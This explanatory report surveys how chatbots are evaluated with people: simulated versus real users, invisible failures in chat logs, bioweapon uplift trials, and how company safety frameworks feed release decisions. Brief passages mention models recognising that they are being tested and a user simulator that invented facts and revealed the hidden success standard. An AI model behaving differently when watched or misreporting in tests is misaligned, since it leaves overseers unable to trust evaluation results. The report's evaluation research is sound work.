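Gemini 1.5 Pro simulated an ordinary user seeking, for example, friendship or help planning a trip, in 960 five-turn conversations with each of four chatbots. Three language models then labelled the replies for 14 behaviours, and a behaviour counted as present if at least two models detected it. For nine of the behaviours, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening reply, so a test with a single question would have missed them.

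To check whether these counts matched people's perceptions, the researchers had 1,101 participants each talk for 10 to 20 minutes to one of two versions of Gemini, the first instructed to show many of the behaviours and the second to show few. Participants rated the first version 4 out of 5 for human-likeness on average, and the second 3.25. Those who used the first version were also more likely to describe it, in their own words, as if it were a person.

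This is good evidence that the behaviours affect how people see a chatbot. It is weaker evidence about the simulator, because Ibrahim and colleagues did not report whether chatbots show the behaviours as often with real users as with simulated ones. The two versions of Gemini were also deliberately extreme, while the four ordinary chatbots had similar profiles, so people might not notice the differences between those four. Separately, raters who read some of the conversations found the simulated user very human-like (4.46 out of 5), though a message can look human and still be unlike what most people would type.

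### An easy customer

The most direct comparison of simulated and real users comes from Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*. They had 451 people take the place of the simulated customer in τ-bench, on 165 tasks such as changing a flight or returning a purchase. They then gave the same tasks to 31 simulators, keeping the chatbot the same.

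| Share of messages that... | People | GPT-4o as the customer |
|---|---|---|
| are short | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| are polite | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| switch to a new approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

A real customer might write "Hi, I need help with a return under Sarah", while a simulated one tends to give a full name, email address, order number and date of purchase. When something goes wrong, people sometimes complain that it is ridiculous, whereas simulators politely suggest an alternative. A chatbot completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators.

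There are several likely reasons. Companies train language models to be clear, thorough and agreeable, and they stay that way when they play the customer. The model also has the whole scenario in its instructions and can repeat any detail exactly. Telling a model that it has no medical knowledge doesn't remove that knowledge. The simulated patient in the Oxford study was GPT-4o, so it was probably much better than a layperson at recognising a good suggestion from a chatbot.

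Better instructions may not make simulated users more realistic. Zhou and colleagues rewrote one simulator's instructions to reflect what they had learned about real customers. Some of its habits became more realistic, but it resembled people less overall. More capable models were not reliably better at simulating users, either.

One weakness of the study is that its human participants were paid to follow a written scenario. Someone who has actually lost the money for a flight may be ruder and more persistent, so the gap between simulators and real customers could be even larger. The task-completion score is also questionable because it depends on an automatic check of the company's database. People judged 71% of the conversations that failed this check to be successful.

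### Scoring the resemblance

Zhou and colleagues combine their results in a User-Sim Index from 0 to 100. For each habit, they compare the simulator's rate *M* with the human rate *H*:

similarity = 100 × 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

For politeness, GPT-4o scores 100 × 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3), or about 48. The index averages the scores for four groups of such habits with two other measures. One is how closely the chatbot's success rate with simulated users matches its success rate with people, and the other is how closely the simulator's ratings of the chatbot match people's ratings. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people, compared with each other in the same way, scored 92.7. The researchers recommend reporting the parts separately because an average can hide a serious fault.

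A second framework uses conversations that took place outside any study. Liu, Yun and colleagues (*Synthetic Users, Real Differences*, 2026) collected about 1,000 real conversations on 16 subjects, from nutrition to job applications. They summarised the task in each one, had seven simulators attempt the same tasks, and compared the two sets of conversations on eight features, including length, emotion, spelling mistakes and personal details.

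Real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. Six of the seven simulators wrote at least twice as much, and one version of GPT-5.2 wrote 2,102 words. Simulated users also praised the chatbot more and revealed more about themselves. A detailed persona made this last problem worse. On a scale where 0 means simulated users reveal the same mix of personal details as real ones, GPT-5.2 scored 58 with a generic persona and 92 with one written for the task. For example, a model told that it is newly diagnosed with diabetes may well mention the diagnosis, while a real patient might just ask what to have for breakfast.

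The simulator closest to real users on most features was UserLM, a small model trained on real users' messages. It had an advantage, though, because some of the test conversations came from its training collection. In Zhou and colleagues' study, UserLM scored only 62.0, lower than most general-purpose models, and it sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. It seems to write like a person but has trouble following a complicated scenario. A simulator that passes on one kind of task therefore needs to be tested again before it is used for another.

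### What a simulator has to get right

Simulated users can match people's average behaviour but still react differently when the chatbot changes. Suppose that real users object to 10% of the replies that agree with them and 30% of the replies that challenge them, while simulated users object to 20% of both. If a chatbot gives equal numbers of each, both groups object to 20% of replies overall. But researchers who used this simulator to study flattery would wrongly conclude that users react the same way to agreement and challenges. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) calls matching the overall rate level fidelity, and matching the change in that rate effect fidelity. To test for effect fidelity, researchers have to change the chatbot and see whether the behaviour of simulated and real users changes by a similar amount.

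Randomly assigning simulated users to conditions doesn't guarantee a fair comparison either. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) argues that an experiment on simulated users is really an observational study. Suppose researchers offer a product to half of their simulated shoppers for $5 and to the other half for $50, without specifying the shoppers' incomes. The model may simulate richer shoppers when the prompt gives the higher price, so the two groups would differ in wealth as well as price. With real shoppers, random assignment would prevent this difference in wealth.

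Researchers also need to check that the simulator follows its instructions. *PresenceBench* (Arroyo Gallego, Ruiz Moreno and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots adapt to information about a user's current state, such as how focused she is. In part of the test, a simulated user had a task, some private facts and rules about when to reveal them. The researchers decided beforehand that the simulator would fail if an audit confirmed that it had broken these rules or made up facts.

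The simulator failed the audit, which found that it had invented the content of a credential and a timestamp and had referred openly to the hidden standard for judging success. Such mistakes can make a chatbot look better or worse for reasons unrelated to its ability, so the researchers withdrew their results on how quickly chatbots resolved a problem in these conversations. They kept people's ratings of the same conversations in the main analysis, which is harder to defend, but they also reported the results without those ratings. Excluding them reduced the number of estimated benefits from telling chatbots about the user's state that were statistically distinguishable from chance from three of eight to two. The researchers deserve credit for publishing the failure, since all of them work for or own shares in the company that developed the method under test.

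Researchers can validate a simulator without repeating every simulated conversation with people. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing many chatbots in simulation, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. The conversations used to improve a simulator should be separate from those used to test it.

Researchers can check simulated customer service users against real ones, but this is much harder with simulated depressed teenagers, because an ethics committee might not allow a trial that would provide real results for comparison. Researchers can still use a simulated teenager to find dangerous replies, since encouraging self-harm is a serious fault whoever receives the reply, but not to estimate how many real teenagers would become dependent on the chatbot.

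### What chat logs show

Chat logs are more realistic than trials with recruited participants because the users have their own reasons for asking. They also capture behaviour too rare to study in a trial, such as the frequent emotional conversations that a few ChatGPT users have.

Logs are much less informative about whether a conversation helped. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) examined 100,000 English conversations from WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 judged that something had gone wrong in 63% of them. The user gave no sign of a problem in 79% of these failures and mixed signs in another 9%, so a company that looked only for complaints would have found about one failure in eight.

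Some users accepted a confident wrong answer, while others got a plausible reply to a question they hadn't quite asked, or left. The ChatBench and Oxford experiments found failures of these kinds when they compared people's final answers with the correct ones, so it is very plausible that such failures are common in ordinary use.

The 79% figure probably overstates how often people stay silent. In 63% of the conversations, the user sent only one message, written before the reply, so the log could not contain a complaint about it. When Potts and Sudhof looked only at longer conversations, the figure fell to 50%. That is a fairer estimate, but a search for complaints would still miss half of the failures.

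The bigger difficulty is that nobody knows what these users wanted, and the researchers couldn't ask them. Someone who leaves after one reply may have given up or got exactly what she needed. Potts and Sudhof had two language models label a sample of the conversations, and the models agreed on 94% of their judgments about failure. But both models worked from the same warning signs, which language models had already extracted. When the models read the conversations directly, agreement fell to 86%. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that they had understood what the users wanted.

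Another problem is that the logs are old. Potts and Sudhof took 2,000 of the single messages and collected new replies from four more recent models. They used only single messages because they didn't trust a simulator to continue the conversations. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, which suggests that chatbots have improved a lot. They also report that most of the remaining failures were still invisible, but this was almost inevitable because the original users never saw the new replies.

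Researchers can rarely tell from logs what caused what, as the studies of voice and text in ChatGPT showed. The companies that run the chatbots hold the best records, and Potts and Sudhof expect outside researchers to struggle to get a steady supply of newer conversations. The users in WildChat got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for making their conversations public, so people with something private to discuss may have stayed away.

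Researchers increasingly combine chat logs with simulated users, using the logs both to train the simulators and to check them. This can make simulated messages more realistic, but a log usually ends before the user acts on the advice. A simulator trained only on logs can learn how a worried patient describes her headache, but not whether she then calls an ambulance.

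## How studies with people enter decisions about releasing AI

Before releasing a new model, an AI company has to judge how much damage the model could do and which safeguards it needs. The largest developers publish policies for this, usually called safety frameworks. For each severe risk, a framework sets a threshold, the level of capability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The thresholds for biological weapons describe how much a model could help a person, so an uplift trial is the most direct way to test whether a model has reached them. But trials take months, so companies start with quicker tests.

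### Thresholds that describe help to a person

The current texts include OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). The table compares one threshold from each.

| Developer | Who gets the help | How much help | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known biological or chemical threat | Tools available in 2021 |
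| Anthropic | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | Enough to "significantly help" them make or obtain, and use, a weapon that could cause catastrophic damage | Not stated |
| Google | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Enough uplift to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale | No generative AI |

None of these thresholds specifies how many people must succeed. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on another OpenAI policy with the same wording, objects that the threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. A trial can't detect percentages as small as that. Suppose 77 novices use a model, as in Active Site's laboratory trial, and none of them completes the task. The highest success rate *p* that is still compatible with this result, at 95% confidence, satisfies

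(1 − *p*)⁷⁷ = 0.05,

which gives about 3.8%. So even if everyone in the trial failed, the model might still allow one novice in 30 to succeed.

Google's threshold requires more than a success rate, because it refers to expected harm:

additional expected harm = number of people who try × increase in their chance of success × harm from each success

A trial with novices can estimate only the middle term, the increase in the chance of success. If a model raises that chance by 5 percentage points, the expected number of extra attacks is 5 if 100 people try and 0.05 if one person does. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google called its estimates of harm highly uncertain because there is so little data.

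A model's measured effect also depends on what it is compared with. Suppose that 5% of novices succeed without AI and that each of four successive models adds 3 percentage points. Comparing each model with the previous one would show only a 3-point gain each time, even though the fourth model adds 12 points compared with no AI. OpenAI and Google avoid this problem by fixing the baseline in their thresholds. Active Site's control group, which could use the internet but not AI, was close to Google's baseline.

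However, Google can take other companies' models into account later, when it decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If another public model is equally capable and has weaker safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. This is a reasonable way to estimate what one release adds, but if every company did the same, the least careful one would set the standard for all. Anthropic raises a similar worry about what would happen if only the careful developers paused, and gives it as a reason for not committing to follow its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

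### Quick tests first

OpenAI begins with tests that it can easily run on many models, and decides in advance which scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. A low score can help rule this out, but a high score doesn't prove it. OpenAI then considers slower evidence, such as experts' attempts to get dangerous help from the model and "resource-intensive third party evaluations". Google similarly sets "alert thresholds" below the critical level so that it has time to respond.

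A company can decide a lot about a release without a trial, as OpenAI did in October 2026 with GPT-Rosalind-6, a biology model it offers only to approved organisations. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), the model has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model, but refuses fewer requests. On a test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, GPT-Rosalind-6 got 78.3% right and GPT-6 Astra got 63.3%. Refusals probably explain most of this gap, since GPT-6 Astra refused 29.2% of the questions and GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4%.

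Refusals can make a model look less capable than it is, so OpenAI also calculates a score that counts every refusal as a correct answer. GPT-Rosalind-6 scored 85.0% this way, above the 80% that OpenAI treats as a sign of high capability. It passed the thresholds for high capability on three of four tests, and OpenAI kept its rating at High, one level below Critical. The biology section of OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026) names eight tests, none of which appears to be a trial with people.

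Leaving out a trial is defensible here. OpenAI already treated the model as high-risk and restricted access to it, so a trial that found uplift among novices would have changed little. But a trial that found no uplift might have shown that the restrictions were too strict, which would be worth knowing because safeguards that block dangerous requests also block some legitimate research.

### What a human study changed at Anthropic

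Claude Opus 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, is the clearest case of a human study contributing to a release decision. Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026) describes two of the company's experiments. In 2024, Anthropic tested people on basic biology procedures and found no evidence that Claude helped them more than the internet did. In a later study, participants had up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for obtaining biological weapons. Some had only the internet, while others also had a Claude model without its usual protections. People with Claude 4 models, especially Opus 4, scored higher and made fewer errors that expert graders considered important.

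Anthropic then switched on stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), which include automatic systems that block dangerous requests and replies. It did so because it could no longer confidently rule out the risk that Opus 4 could guide a novice to a working weapon. It did not claim to have shown that the model could do this. The participants only wrote plans, and a real attempt would also take materials, practical skill and persistence.

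Whether a company requires proof of danger or proof of safety can matter more than the result of the trial. Active Site's main result was compatible with models either lowering novices' success rate or more than doubling it. On this evidence, a company that adds safeguards only after a trial demonstrates uplift would add none, while one that adds them unless a trial rules out a doubling would add them. OpenAI reports that it has sometimes followed the second rule, treating models as past a threshold because it couldn't show that they weren't.

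The choice of rule also affects which trials a company has reason to run. Under the first rule, a company that wants to avoid the cost of safeguards benefits from running a small trial, which will probably find nothing significant. Under the second, a small trial doesn't help that company because the confidence interval will be too wide to rule anything out. The second rule therefore encourages better studies as well as more caution.

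Anthropic has continued to run trials of this kind. *Section 2*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the results of a virology planning exercise. People with Mythos Preview made an average of 4.3 critical errors, compared with 6.6 for people with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for people with Opus 4.5. No participant produced a complete protocol. People with Opus 4.6 made one more error on average than people with the older Opus 4.5, which suggests that differences of this size may come from chance or from who took part. On two long virology tasks that the model did alone, Mythos Preview scored 0.81 and 0.94, above the mark of 0.80, and these scores were more alarming than the plans that people wrote with it.

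Anthropic concluded that the later Claude Mythos 5 had not reached the company's second biology threshold, which concerns new kinds of weapon, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. This threshold is about help for a well-funded team that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists worldwide. A trial with undergraduates provides little evidence about such a team, and a trial with enough suitable teams would be extremely hard to arrange.

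Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold. Some flexibility makes sense when tests go out of date within months, but it prevents outsiders from telling which trial result would have changed the decision. Companies could reduce this problem by publishing, before a trial starts, what they would do if the uplift were, say, 5 or 15 percentage points.

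Google's position has also become less clear. In July 2026 Helen King, a vice president at Google DeepMind, said in Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* that the company would not launch a model that was reaching a critical level without appropriate safeguards, and that no model had reached that point. Google has since released Gemini 4 Argon with a 217-page safety report. According to *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi's commentary on the model's safety documents, Google could not rule out that the model had reached several thresholds.

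### What governments ask for and do

Safety frameworks began as voluntary policies, but some now have a legal purpose. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* partly to meet the requirements of California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the EU code, the framework is the public summary of how OpenAI assesses and reduces what the code calls systemic risks. OpenAI lists four: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model.

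OpenAI treats manipulation differently from the other three. It describes its approach as exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may deal with these risks better than testing a model beforehand. This view has some support. A propaganda campaign needs accounts and an audience as well as a persuasive model, and hidden persuasion had almost no effect in Kalla's eight-week field experiment. But monitoring can detect that someone is using a model for propaganda without measuring whether anyone believes it. Persuasion experiments are also much quicker than laboratory trials because each participant may need only one conversation, so lack of time is a poor reason to skip them before release.

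Rather than only asking companies for documents, the British government has helped to run studies through its AI Security Institute, including the largest persuasion experiments and the study of real petitions. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that Britain has also set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic. The lab aims to speed up medical research and to ensure that AI doesn't help anyone build a biological weapon. Trials of uplift will therefore have to compete for the money, but a small share of the budget would pay for several trials like Active Site's.

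### Four people for more than a year

Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, and four people worked on it for over a year. They had to design and pilot the laboratory tasks, get ethics approval and recruit 153 participants before the eight weeks of laboratory work could begin. Luca Righetti argues in his METR article that the shortage of people who can run such trials is a bigger obstacle than money, and he thinks a permanent team could work faster than one starting from scratch. AI companies could pool the cost, or government institutes could run the trials.

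Four leading models came out during the trial, but Righetti notes that most of the costs are fixed, so it is easy to give participants one more model. But Active Site's participants could choose among models from three companies, so the trial couldn't measure how much any one model helped. A company that wants to measure the effect of its own model needs a separate group of people for it. A well-powered trial might require 440 people per group, so comparing one model with the internet would take 880 people, and each additional model would take another 440.

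Companies also change their thresholds. Anthropic (2026) lists four versions of its policy that took effect between February and May 2026, and a fifth followed in July. The May version revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework, much of which dates from 2023, as its models approach or cross the thresholds in it. A company could therefore replace a threshold before a team finishes a year-long trial designed to test it.

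Time pressure affects simpler tests too. In 2024 Anthropic finished a round of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval between evaluations to six months, because rushed testers might fail to get a model to perform at its best.

### A trial every six months

Righetti proposes running trials about twice a year and benchmarks on every model in between, so the timing of trials would no longer depend on the release schedule. Each trial would show how well novices do using models with known benchmark scores, which would help companies interpret the scores of models released before the next trial.

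There is too little data so far to tell from a model's test score how much it would help a novice in a laboratory. OpenAI's o3, one of the models in Active Site's trial, scored about 44% on the Virology Capabilities Test, and Claude Mythos Preview scored 57%. Nobody knows whether those extra points would help a novice, because no comparable trial has been published with a model that scores so high. Even with two trials a year, it would take several years to establish a pattern, and by then the best models might get nearly every question on the test right.

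The result for novices without AI should stay useful for longer. Specialists used to disagree widely about how many novices could do this work with only the internet. The new estimate will help future researchers judge how many participants they need and what an uplift of 15 percentage points would mean.

The main drawback of the proposal is delay. Suppose each trial takes two months and tests only the models available when it begins. A model released the day after a trial starts would not be tested until the next one began six months later. It would be in public use for about eight months before anyone had trial results, and longer if the analysis took time. Righetti suggests that in periods when evidence is needed constantly, researchers could run a continuous trial, recruiting new participants as new models come out.

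Waiting for the trial is acceptable only if the company can still tighten its safeguards afterwards, so for a model with downloadable weights the trial would have to come before release. The proposal also fails if a single catastrophic misuse is reasonably likely during the wait, or if models improve so fast between trials that the last result is weak evidence about the newest model.

It would also fail if the company had no safeguards ready. Righetti estimates that recent systems for blocking dangerous biology requests took teams of engineers months to develop. If a company took four months to build them and started only after a trial found a problem, the eight months of exposure would become twelve. Righetti therefore advises companies to build and test safeguards before a trial shows that they need them. This would also give companies time to adjust the safeguards so that they block fewer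 harmless scientific questions.

### When the model needs no user

A more basic objection is that trials with novices are becoming the wrong test. A novice's questions and her understanding of the answers limit what she can get from a model. But if a model can work for hours without a person, an attacker may need to do little more than state a goal. On this view, a trial in which novices fail makes a model seem safer than it is, and companies should concentrate on testing what models can do alone.

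This argument is strongest for cyberattacks. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them "without a person guiding each step". A study comparing novices with and without Astra would add little to that finding.

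Developers are starting to test models' abilities in biology in the same way. A model falls in OpenAI's highest tier for biological risk if it could make a dangerous agent without human intervention when connected to laboratory equipment. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much laboratory work GPT-6.2 Astra can do by itself. In a simulation, the model had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design checks on its first results.

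But a simulation leaves out mistakes such as dropping a sample or failing to notice that the cells are dying, so its score could be as poor a guide to real laboratory work as a benchmark score. Models may also recognise that they are being tested. thezvi reports that Gemini 4 Argon is much more likely to do this than its predecessor, though it is unclear how much this affects the results. Eight weeks of confused messages from real novices would probably look more like ordinary use.

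Tests of the model alone can't replace studies with people for assessing harms to users. A model reaches Google's exploratory threshold for manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes situations, and counting its manipulative replies can't show whether it does. *Critical human-AI use scenarios and interaction modes for societal impact evaluations* argues that studies with people can also guide remedies, for example by showing which labels help people recognise false AI-generated content. The paper acknowledges that effects on society are hard to infer from effects on individuals.

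Some safeguards also depend on people. OpenAI requires GPT-Rosalind-6's customers to have qualified people review its output before it informs experiments, publications or important decisions, according to Infobae. Whether this improves safety depends on how many errors the reviewers catch, which researchers can measure by planting errors in the output. Such studies become more important as models work autonomously for longer, because a reviewer may have to check the result of several hours' work instead of a single answer.

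The best test depends on the risk. Tests of the model alone are the better guide for cyberattacks, while manipulation and human review have to be studied with people. The choice is harder for biology, because a model can now do much of the planning but usually still needs someone to do the physical work. A trial that gives novices a chat window may soon underestimate the help available to them. Researchers could instead give them an agent that plans the whole project, provides instructions for each step and checks photographs of each result, then count how many novices finish.
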